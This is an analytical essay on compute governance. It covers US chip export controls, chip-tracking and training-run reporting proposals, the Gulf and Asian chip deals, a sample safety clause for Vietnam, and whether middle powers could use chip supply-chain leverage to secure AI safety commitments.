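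The department would have a year after the bill became law to bring in the first requirements. It would then have until the end of the second year to assess stronger methods and two more years to impose them. If the President signed the bill this month, the first checks could start in December 2027, while tamper-resistant ones might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman points out that these are maximums and the department could move faster.

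Congress seems likely to pass some chip measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The defence bill that House Republicans published on 8 December includes chip tracking, a role for Congress in approving exports of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden National Security Council official, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House had not yet voted when the bill was published.

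Chip tracking would give governments some of the information that a safety agreement needs. But under Huizenga's version, the requirements wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. The Commerce Department would also own the records and have no duty to share them with partners or an international body.

### Reporting large training runs

The last tool concerns what people do with the chips. A developer that plans a training run above a set number of operations tells a government before starting, as President Biden's order once required. Under Belfield's proposal, developers would first give notice, then submit a written case that the run is acceptably safe, and might eventually need permission, much as companies do before launching a rocket.

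A government can check the reports against the hardware. At the utilisation assumed for Japan's Noetra, a data centre with 5,600 H100 equivalents would need about 300 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors who knew its size could rule out a secret run of that scale in a few months. Auditors could also use a method Belfield describes, in which they send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditors learn whether a chip is in use without learning what it is computing.

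A reporting requirement fails if its threshold goes out of date, which is likely given Ball's estimate of algorithmic progress. A developer could also avoid reporting by dividing a training run into stages that each fall below the threshold. Governments would have to revise the threshold regularly and count all the compute that goes into a model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to attach conditions to chip access. It divided countries into three groups.

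| Group | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle group | Most others, including Lithuania, Vietnam, India and the UAE | About 50,000 H100s per country in total for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia and about twenty others, plus Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

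The United States bargained through exceptions for the middle group. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with Washington's could double its cap to 100,000. A company based in a middle-group country could apply for approval to buy up to 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting and reported to BIS. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap.

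Approved cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could build in the middle group without using up a country's cap. But they could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one of those countries and no more than 25% outside the United States and its close partners. The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The exceptions offered a strong incentive, since an approved company could buy more than six times its country's basic allowance. But the conditions covered theft, resale and Chinese access, so a company could meet them without testing any models for dangerous abilities.

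The rule also caused resentment, for example by giving Lithuania worse terms than Germany although both belong to the EU and NATO. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that it would damage relations with dozens of countries. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the bargain.

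### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates is better evidence that conditions can change behavior. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the country's main AI company, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, giving up a major supplier to get American technology. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE promised to protect American technology from diversion.

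In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on the condition that they meet security and reporting requirements.

On 10 July 2026 the United States greatly eased its controls on exports of AI chips and military equipment to the UAE (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and the American firms Amazon and xAI, no longer need a licence for AI chips and servers. The UAE became the first Arab country in export group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). Saudi Arabia remains in a group for which the November rule restored licence requirements.

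Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investment of more than $1 trillion there. The department did not cite AI safety. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what Washington got in return.

The department also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify.

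Washington can still remove a company from the approved list, but it no longer reviews each shipment, so it has fewer occasions to ask for anything. If it had wanted the Emirati data centres to report large training runs, the best time to ask was before July 2026. The United States gave up that opportunity for reasons unrelated to AI, and the same could easily happen with Vietnam.

### Japan and South Korea

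Two agreements that the United States signed in October 2025 come closer to linking chips with AI safety. These "Technology Prosperity Deals", signed with Japan on 28 October and with South Korea a day later, each cover several technologies. In both, the governments want to promote exports of complete AI systems, including the chips, and to work together on protecting sensitive technology.

Both also provide for the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to work with the partner's AI safety institute on common standards and on measuring what advanced models can do. Few other technology agreements include any safety work.

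Japanese and Korean companies can buy chips whether or not the institutes ever meet, and neither document is legally binding. Two days after the document with Seoul was signed, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and companies. The institutes would have more influence if the governments had agreed, for example, that very large new data centres would give the institutes access for testing.

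### The order to Anthropic

In a June 2026 order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models rather than to chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that an item needs a licence without publishing a general rule. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, writes that the order followed the discovery that users could get around the models' safeguards, and that it was the first American export control aimed directly at AI model weights. If this is right, the order did have a safety reason, though it was specifically to protect against foreign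 misuse. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of Pax Silica, said more generally that Washington was careful about releasing its most advanced models so that partners wouldn't come under attack.

No partner government had a say in the order. A country with its own chips and open-weight models is safer from such orders than one that rents its AI. But Washington can still refuse it new chips, as Brookings notes of Japan's Noetra.

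Safety conditions are also easier to enforce on rented access, because a supplier can withdraw it the same day. Someone who wanted partner countries to accept testing or reporting could therefore offer access to models first and large clusters later. The suspension also shows why customer checks matter, since a company that knew its users could have applied the order to far fewer of them.

### What the conditions protect

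Some conditions protect technology from rivals, while others concern the safety of the AI itself. The table sorts the American measures by their requirements in each category.

| Measure | To protect technology | To make AI safer |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Secure data centres, no resale, limits on Chinese access | Protection of large models' weights |
| Gulf approvals, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | None announced |
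| Japan and South Korea agreements, 2025 | Cooperation on protecting technology | Joint work by testing institutes, but not as a condition |
| Anthropic order, June 2026 | No access for foreign nationals | Reportedly a response to weak safeguards |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Access only for approved companies | None announced |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese firms | None |
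| Chip Security Act, proposed | Audits or location checks abroad | None |

Most of the conditions protect technology. BIS says the November rule is meant to stop anyone from getting around existing restrictions through remote computing (BIS, 2026). This aim overlaps with safety, since secure data centres protect weights and chip records could help verify a limit on training. But a partner could meet every requirement in the middle column and still train a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

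### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only where safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency apply. An International AI Agency would set similar safeguards for AI, and participating states would export large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that met them.

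The agreement would need few founding members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea together control the steps in chip production that nobody can easily replace. Members would track their chips and regulate frontier AI at home. In return, they could buy advanced chips freely and know that other buyers followed the same rules.

Under Belfield's proposal, states outside the agreement would be unable to import enough chips for frontier training, but could gain access later by complying. Ordinary chip trade would continue because the restrictions would cover only the newest AI chips, which Belfield puts at less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that would attract developers with lax rules.

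The plan has four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies.
2. Suppliers document each transfer, and auditors check some of them at random.
3. Chips have built-in security features, such as location checks.
4. Members refuse chips to states that don't take part in the International AI Agency.

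Belfield discusses the objections that controls encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, that the agreement would divide the world into countries that may have advanced AI and countries that may not, and that it might increase tension with China. Belfield relied on assessments that smuggling was fairly small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. On China, Belfield replies that the current controls cut it off entirely, while the agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

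The proposal is outdated in another way. Belfield expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent having their access to chips limited until they had rules for frontier AI. The UAE now gets chips without a licence, and the US never asked for such rules.

The United States might not qualify either. Mills reports that President Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licences before release. If members applied the agreement evenly, Taiwan would have to stop sending its newest accelerators to American buyers until Washington adopted binding rules. Washington would be very unlikely to join on those terms, and the agreement could hardly work without American technology. The five could more realistically start by sharing chip records, which would not commit them to refusing any buyer.

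### Pax Pass

Pax Silica may already be building a small part of the system needed to keep such records. In June 2026 Helberg announced Pax Pass, a scheme for partners that ship valuable AI supply chain goods through Panama. Shippers would get faster processing in return for advance approval and checks on their cargo.

In August the State Department invited bids for Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking platform that appears to be the same project or a closely related one. According to Bureaucracy Times, it would begin in Panama, combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments with cryptography and use AI to pick out risky ones. Applications closed after eight days. The department expected to make up to three awards of at most $50 million each, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, and by 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no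 evidence of an award.

If it works, the platform could support the second phase of Belfield's plan, because auditors would need a tamper-proof record of each transfer. The reward also makes sense, since shippers who agree to checks would save time. But the system would track boxes rather than chips, and smugglers often divert chips after a legitimate delivery. Panama is also an unlikely route for AI chips, most of which probably travel by air from Asia because they are so valuable for their weight. Machinery and minerals are more likely to pass through the canal.

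To be useful for AI safety, the platform would have to track individual accelerators by serial number as far as the data centre. Someone other than the State Department would also need access. Bureaucracy Times notes that the plan leaves open who would control the data and how companies could correct mistakes.

### A sample clause, tried on Vietnam

None of the precedents requires a partner to tell others about dangerous AI. The clause below illustrates how short such a condition could be. It assumes an agreement in which the United States supplies chips to Vietnam.

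1. Vietnam keeps a register of every data centre with more than 1,000 AI accelerators, including serial numbers and owners, and updates it every three months.
2. Anyone who plans a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations in one of these data centres tells both governments 30 days before it starts.
3. Before releasing the model, the developer lets a testing institute that both governments accept examine it. The developer reports serious incidents to both governments within three days.
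4. The institute may inspect each data centre twice a year at two days' notice. It checks serial numbers and operating records but sees no data or code.
5. While Vietnam keeps these terms, the United States decides on chip licences for the listed data centres within 60 days. If Vietnam breaks them and doesn't correct the problem within 60 days, the United States may refuse new licences.

If FPT buys about 5,600 H100 equivalents for its planned data centres, the chips would take about 30 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A 90-day training run would therefore require notice under a 10²⁵ threshold. The choice of threshold matters because at 10²⁶, FPT would have to use all the chips for most of a year before it had to report. Checking 59 randomly chosen serial numbers during an inspection would probably reveal whether 5% of the chips, about 280, had gone to China.

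Singapore's testing institute could do the work and would be easier for Hanoi to accept than an American one. Vietnam would also need to extend its AI law to cover training.

The fifth term depends on Vietnam still needing licences. If the Commerce Department takes Vietnam out of the restricted country groups, as President Trump promised in February 2026, it will have no licences to refuse, and the United States would need another penalty, such as returning Vietnam to those groups. Hanoi could also fairly complain that American developers have no federal duty to report their own training runs. It might accept the term anyway, because its chip supply is uncertain and a decision within 60 days would be valuable.

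For now, the clause would improve safety only modestly, because FPT's site would be far too small for a frontier training run. The same clause would achieve much more in Japan, which will have far more compute at Noetra and has its own AI safety institute.

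## What happens when middle powers use the supply chain as pressure

A clause like the one for Vietnam works only if the supplier is willing to withhold chips until the buyer agrees. The United States can do that alone, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would probably have to act together, and they would be pressuring Washington or Beijing, the two governments best able to retaliate.

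No group of suppliers has tried to use the supply chain to win an AI safety commitment. The closest evidence comes from recent disputes over chips, chipmaking machines and the metals used in them. None of the governments involved was seeking anything related to AI safety, but the disputes give some idea of when supply chain pressure works and how long it takes.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls

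In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. American toolmakers stood to lose business to ASML and Tokyo Electron, so Washington pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules. The three reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and Washington had most of what it wanted by September. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment took effect in July, and a Dutch licence requirement for the more advanced DUV immersion machines followed on 1 September.

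The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service machines in Chinese plants, even models they are no longer allowed to sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines at China's most advanced plants.

China's retaliation achieved little. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their export rule, Beijing announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan withdrew any of its controls. Chinese chipmakers had more success buying chipmaking machines while they still could, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024.

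Pressure through the chip supply chain can therefore produce binding rules within a year. But in this case the stronger country pressed allies that relied on it for parts and protection to restrict sales to someone else. A safety coalition would be asking the stronger country to accept limits on itself.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes, which carmakers buy in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse the company's decisions under a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the US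 restrictions on Wingtech.

China replied on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting finished parts. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of them to China for assembly and testing. Within weeks Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages.

China agreed to let shipments resume after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. The Dutch were not at the meeting that eased the crisis. They didn't lose everything, because an Amsterdam court had separately suspended Zhang and he stayed out.

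Nexperia's chips cost very little, but carmakers had only a few weeks of stock and would have needed months to approve replacements. Assembly gave China leverage because Beijing was willing to disrupt a Chinese-owned company. Vietnam also has assembly plants but could hardly take that risk.

### China's rare earth controls

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets for car motors, aircraft and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and in May a shortage of magnets closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week. China and the United States then cut their tariffs, and the same dispute led to the trade deal that let Siemens EDA resume software sales to China.

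China tried again on 9 October, adding five more metals to its controls and claiming control over foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does under its foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, while the United States cut a tariff by ten percentage points and postponed its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Al Jazeera's *US senators unveil bill to keep Trump from allowing AI chip sales* (2025) notes that the Commerce Department imposed and then rolled back curbs on Nvidia's H20 chips as it faced the Chinese controls.

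China met all three of Dylan's conditions for real leverage. American factories couldn't replace the metals quickly, they stood to lose more than China did from an interruption, and China could withstand the retaliation. China was also a single government, so it didn't have to keep partners in agreement.

The concessions it won were easy to make, though, because Washington could postpone a rule or cut a tariff without changing how any American company built AI. They also loosened controls on technology going to China, so they probably made compute a little harder to govern. And the United States has started to reduce its dependence. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, the main American rare earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

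### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is Congress's attempt to complete the export controls that Washington began in 2022. The bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give allied supplier countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment and stop servicing machines in listed Chinese plants. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the equipment or restrict the American parts inside it. According to Senate Democrats, the senators behind the companion bill wanted to cut off every plant of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

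Freifeld reports that the first House version of the MATCH Act alarmed chip companies in America and abroad, and that its sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered a revised version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, less than three weeks after its introduction. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors, so the bill has support from both parties.

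China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan expects a milder loss of 10% of ASML's 2028 revenue, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). That would mean ASML kept about half its Chinese business or found other buyers.

The ban on servicing would matter most to China. Some experts told ChinaTalk that machines in Chinese plants could stop working within a year without servicing. ChinaTalk is less sure, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire local engineers in China, who could go to work for the chipmakers. Spare parts would be harder to replace, and China has no good substitute in lithography. A Dutch embargo against American chipmakers would run into the same problem, because many ASML engineers in American plants live nearby and the Dutch government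 could hardly stop them from taking jobs with Intel.

The Dutch have lobbied against the bill. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed them, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The White House told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's initiative, 葉 reports. There is no sign that the Dutch have threatened to withhold machines or parts from American companies.

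The Act's prospects were still unclear on 8 December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought it too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). House Republicans nevertheless included it in the defence bill they published later that day. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby in Washington on 9 and 10 December. If the President signs the Act at the end of the month and the 150-day period is unchanged, allies will have until the end of May 2027.

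### When allies won

America's allies have beaten this sort of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their subsidiaries in Europe to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told companies on their territory to continue the work. Washington withdrew the sanctions about five months after extending them to the subsidiaries.

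ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would provoke such a revolt. It notes that Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and that both have largely accepted that American rules apply to their equipment. It adds that Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, whereas ASML's Chinese sales matter mainly to ASML. This argument seems right, although the Dutch government now treats the question as a matter of sovereignty.

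| Case | What one side wanted | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | Europeans wanted American sanctions on their companies withdrawn | Washington withdrew them | About 5 months |
| Dutch and Japanese controls, 2022–23 | Washington wanted allies to stop selling advanced machines to China | Both governments restricted sales but not servicing | About 11 months |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Beijing wanted the Dutch order lifted | The minister suspended it, but Zhang stayed out | About 7 weeks |
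| Rare earths, October 2025 | Beijing wanted lower tariffs and looser export rules | Washington granted some of both for a year | 3 weeks |
| MATCH Act, 2026 | Congress wants allies to match American controls and end servicing | Undecided | 8 months so far |

Both quick results came from goods that factories use up, unlike ASML's machines. In every case, the winner also wanted something easy to see, such as the end of an order or a new licence requirement. A promise to test AI models before release would be harder to extract, because the supplier would have to check for years whether developers were keeping it.

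### Three suppliers and one private deal

Any member of a coalition of suppliers can also make its own deal with the target, a problem China didn't have with rare earths. A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose three governments ask the United States to let international inspectors into its largest data centres. One country supplies machines, one chemicals and one memory chips. Each government values the inspections at 10 points. A government that withholds supplies loses points through reduced sales and retaliation: 4 for the machine or chemical supplier, and 7 for the memory supplier, which sells more to American customers. The United States will agree to inspections only if all three withhold supplies, since it could outlast any two.

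| | Machine supplier | Chemical supplier | Memory supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three hold out | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Memory supplier takes a private deal | −4 | −4 | 4 |

All three would gain by holding out together. But Washington can offer the memory supplier a deal worth 4 points, perhaps lower tariffs or guaranteed deliveries of accelerators. That is more than the 3 points it would get by holding out, so it accepts, Washington refuses the inspections, and the other two have taken losses for nothing. They can foresee this, so they may never hold out at all.

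A supplier outside the group has an even easier choice, because if the other three won the inspections, it would enjoy the safety benefits without giving anything up. Each government would therefore prefer that the others apply the pressure.

### Side payments and disasters

The other two could each give the memory supplier 1 point to stay. All three would then end up with 5, which beats Washington's offer of 4. But Washington can raise its offer to 6, which could break up the coalition. It has to win over only one member, while the coalition's total gain of 15 isn't enough to give all three more than 5 each.

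If there is only an even chance that Washington gives in, the expected gains fall to 1, 1 and −2. They add up to zero, so the members have no net gain to share.

Side payments could be compensation for lost sales, shared stocks of accelerators, or a promise to buy what a member can no longer sell. The EU could fund some of this for the Netherlands and Germany from its common budget, but they share no such budget with Japan, South Korea or Taiwan.

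A visible AI disaster would change the numbers more than any payment could. If it doubled the value of inspections to 20 points, a coalition with an even chance of success would again expect gains of 6, 6 and 3. Washington might also oppose inspections less, and voters in the supplier countries would accept higher costs.

The response to Chernobyl suggests what governments might agree on after an AI disaster. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a treaty that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose effects could cross borders. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, and it relies mostly on states reviewing one another's reports. After an AI disaster, supplier states might similarly win incident reporting within months, but limits on training could take much longer. Governments that had prepared a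 draft beforehand would be in a better position to ask for those limits.

### A shared trigger

Governments could also agree in advance on what would make them act. For example, all three suppliers could pass laws that suspend shipments to any country where a developer trains a model above a certain size without outside testing. No supplier would have to act first, and a minister under pressure from Washington could truthfully say that the law left no choice. According to ChinaTalk, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has told Congress that being able to refer a question to lawmakers is useful in talks with China. The MATCH Act also sets conditions for action in advance, but it is aimed at the suppliers.

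A trigger can also include a penalty for leaving. In the example, a penalty of 2 points would cut the value of the private deal from 4 to 2, and the memory supplier would do better to stay. But parliaments can repeal laws, and a government that is losing billions in exports will be tempted to decide that the trigger's conditions haven't been met.

### The Conjecture and ControlAI plan

People at Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed the most ambitious plan built on shared triggers. They want middle powers to sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans. They don't assume the United States or China would join at the start.

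Members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. If a country then pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of checks, members would escalate from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would set the penalty for each breach in advance and impose it together, so that any retaliation would fall on all of them.

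The checks could come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan is a way to push both countries into such an agreement.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The EU and Japan together pass the first threshold but have only about 7% of the world's population. Adding India would meet both thresholds, but India has joined US-led chip pacts, so it would be an unlikely founding member. The thresholds also don't measure power over the chip supply. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have less than 3% of the world's people, yet an embargo without them would hardly slow AI development.

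The plan's answer to the defection problem is that its trade restrictions make staying outside more costly as the group grows, and each superpower has to worry that the other will join first. Past some size, governments would join for ordinary economic reasons, but that size is hard to reach while the members are few and the costs are high. Supporters accept that Washington could press members one at a time. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, and think the plan would ultimately need governments that truly feared extinction or permanent rule by one superpower.

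Supply chain pressure could also fail if it comes too late. If the world's compute keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, a country that received no new chips for a year would end up with about 30% of what it would otherwise have had. That is a big loss for a country ten years from superintelligence, but a country that expects to get there within months could perhaps bear it. People at Conjecture and ControlAI want governments to act early for this reason, and also include self-defence in their proposal. But hardly any government would sign a treaty that might oblige it to consider attacking a nuclear power's data centres.

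Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes using the same leverage differently. It expects the United States to need its allies' chips, machines and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China. It therefore argues that allies should insist on access to frontier models, and be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refuses. They might later demand a slowdown in AI development, or even the ability to disable American data centres if Washington cut them off. Forethought admits that governments today are far from considering a threat to switch sides, and that Washington might refuse a slowdown because it would lose so much by pausing.

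Threatening to sell to China would be a strange way to promote AI safety. American law can already block most of the sales, and any that went through would give the second-largest AI power more compute and probably intensify the race that the allies wanted to slow.

### Leicht's case for resilience at home

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that the whole approach is mistaken. He writes that the Conjecture and ControlAI plan accurately describes what it would take to stop the superpowers, and so shows that middle powers can't do it. Under the plan, they would have no way to back out and would gain a lot by defecting, and he calls it an impossible sell to governments with such different politics.

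He also thinks such plans do harm because they let American opponents of AI regulation describe safety as a foreign attempt to control American companies. They also make middle-power governments stop listening to advisers who want them to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. He would rather have safety advocates help these countries defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, cope with lost jobs and tax revenue, and use their growing defence budgets to develop protective technology.

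The cases support much of this. The Dutch are struggling to keep control of their own exports, so they are in a poor position to dictate terms for American AI. Leicht accepts that countries important to the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal".

The better cyber defences and retraining schemes he proposes instead would help a country deal with criminals and unemployment, but would do much less if a developer in California or Hangzhou lost control of a very powerful system. Anyone who thinks this is likely has reason to keep looking for influence over developers, even if they are unlikely to succeed.

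His criticism also applies best to large public demands. He says rules made abroad work best when officials settle them quietly, before politicians take much interest. A Dutch request for data on where ASML's machines are, or for a seat on an inspection team, might still be settled that way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted some commitments on disclosure and shutdown in the Paris Call without any supply-chain pressure.

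### Shared capacity

The Brookings proposal would have middle powers pool resources without threatening anyone. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the costs of large training runs, computing power and testing, and each would decide how to use the results. Governments would promise to buy from one another's companies, especially for hospitals, power grids and railways, where they care about who controls a system as well as its price.

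Brookings advises the partners against using lithography machines or memory to apply pressure, because that would cause the confrontation they want to avoid. It says that they and the United States depend on each other, which gives both sides reason for restraint. It still expects Washington to react, perhaps with conditions on Nvidia's processors, tariffs on chips or pressure through military alliances. The draft letter that would make partners choose between Pax Silica and "duplicative" groups adds to that worry.

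The MATCH Act is a difficult case for the view that mutual dependence restrains governments. The United States depends on ASML more than on almost any other foreign company, yet Congress is still considering whether to override Dutch export policy. Mutual dependence may restrain a government only if that government thinks the other side might use the dependence as pressure.

Funding is another problem. Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but existing European and national programmes could plausibly supply tens of billions. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Japan's Noetra, which Brookings takes as a starting point, also depends on Nvidia.

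The proposal also isn't mainly about safety, and shared training runs could add another group of capable developers. But the partners would gain testing facilities, and some of the measures would strengthen their bargaining position whether or not they meant to use it. Brookings recommends joint stocks of accelerators and workloads that can move between cloud providers. Both would help a coalition survive retaliation, which the Netherlands probably couldn't do today. A group that could hold out for a year would be taken more seriously even if it made no threats.

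### Suppliers as brokers

Some advocates expect middle powers to achieve more by bringing the superpowers together than by pressuring them. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* suggests that middle powers encourage safety cooperation with both sides through universities, non-governmental organisations and shared digital resources, and join as many AI safety groups as they can. Supplier states could also contribute their companies' knowledge of how AI chips are made and where the chipmaking machines are.

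Most of these middle powers have taken sides by joining Pax Silica or enforcing export controls against China, so Beijing would have good reason to suspect that a Dutch inspector's findings would reach Washington first. The Asia Research Institute itself expects Western alliances and distrust of Beijing to lead middle powers to work with Silicon Valley before China.

A broker doesn't have to be neutral on everything, though. Norway, a NATO member, hosted the secret talks between Israel and the Palestinians that led to the Oslo Accords in 1993. Both sides may need to trust a technical broker even less if they can check its methods.

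The ban on nuclear tests is a useful precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of scientists in Geneva began working out how to detect underground explosions with a worldwide network of seismic stations. The superpowers were then far from agreeing to a complete ban. When negotiators agreed on one in 1996, they could base its monitoring system on the group's work.

Engineers from the chip-supplying countries could do something similar for AI by testing ways to count accelerators and detect large training runs, with Chinese and American specialists taking part. Singapore would be a natural host because it has good relations with both superpowers. Nobody would have to threaten an embargo, and no single government could wreck the work by making a private deal. But it could take a long time. The test ban took twenty years to go from the first meetings to a treaty, and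 the treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it.
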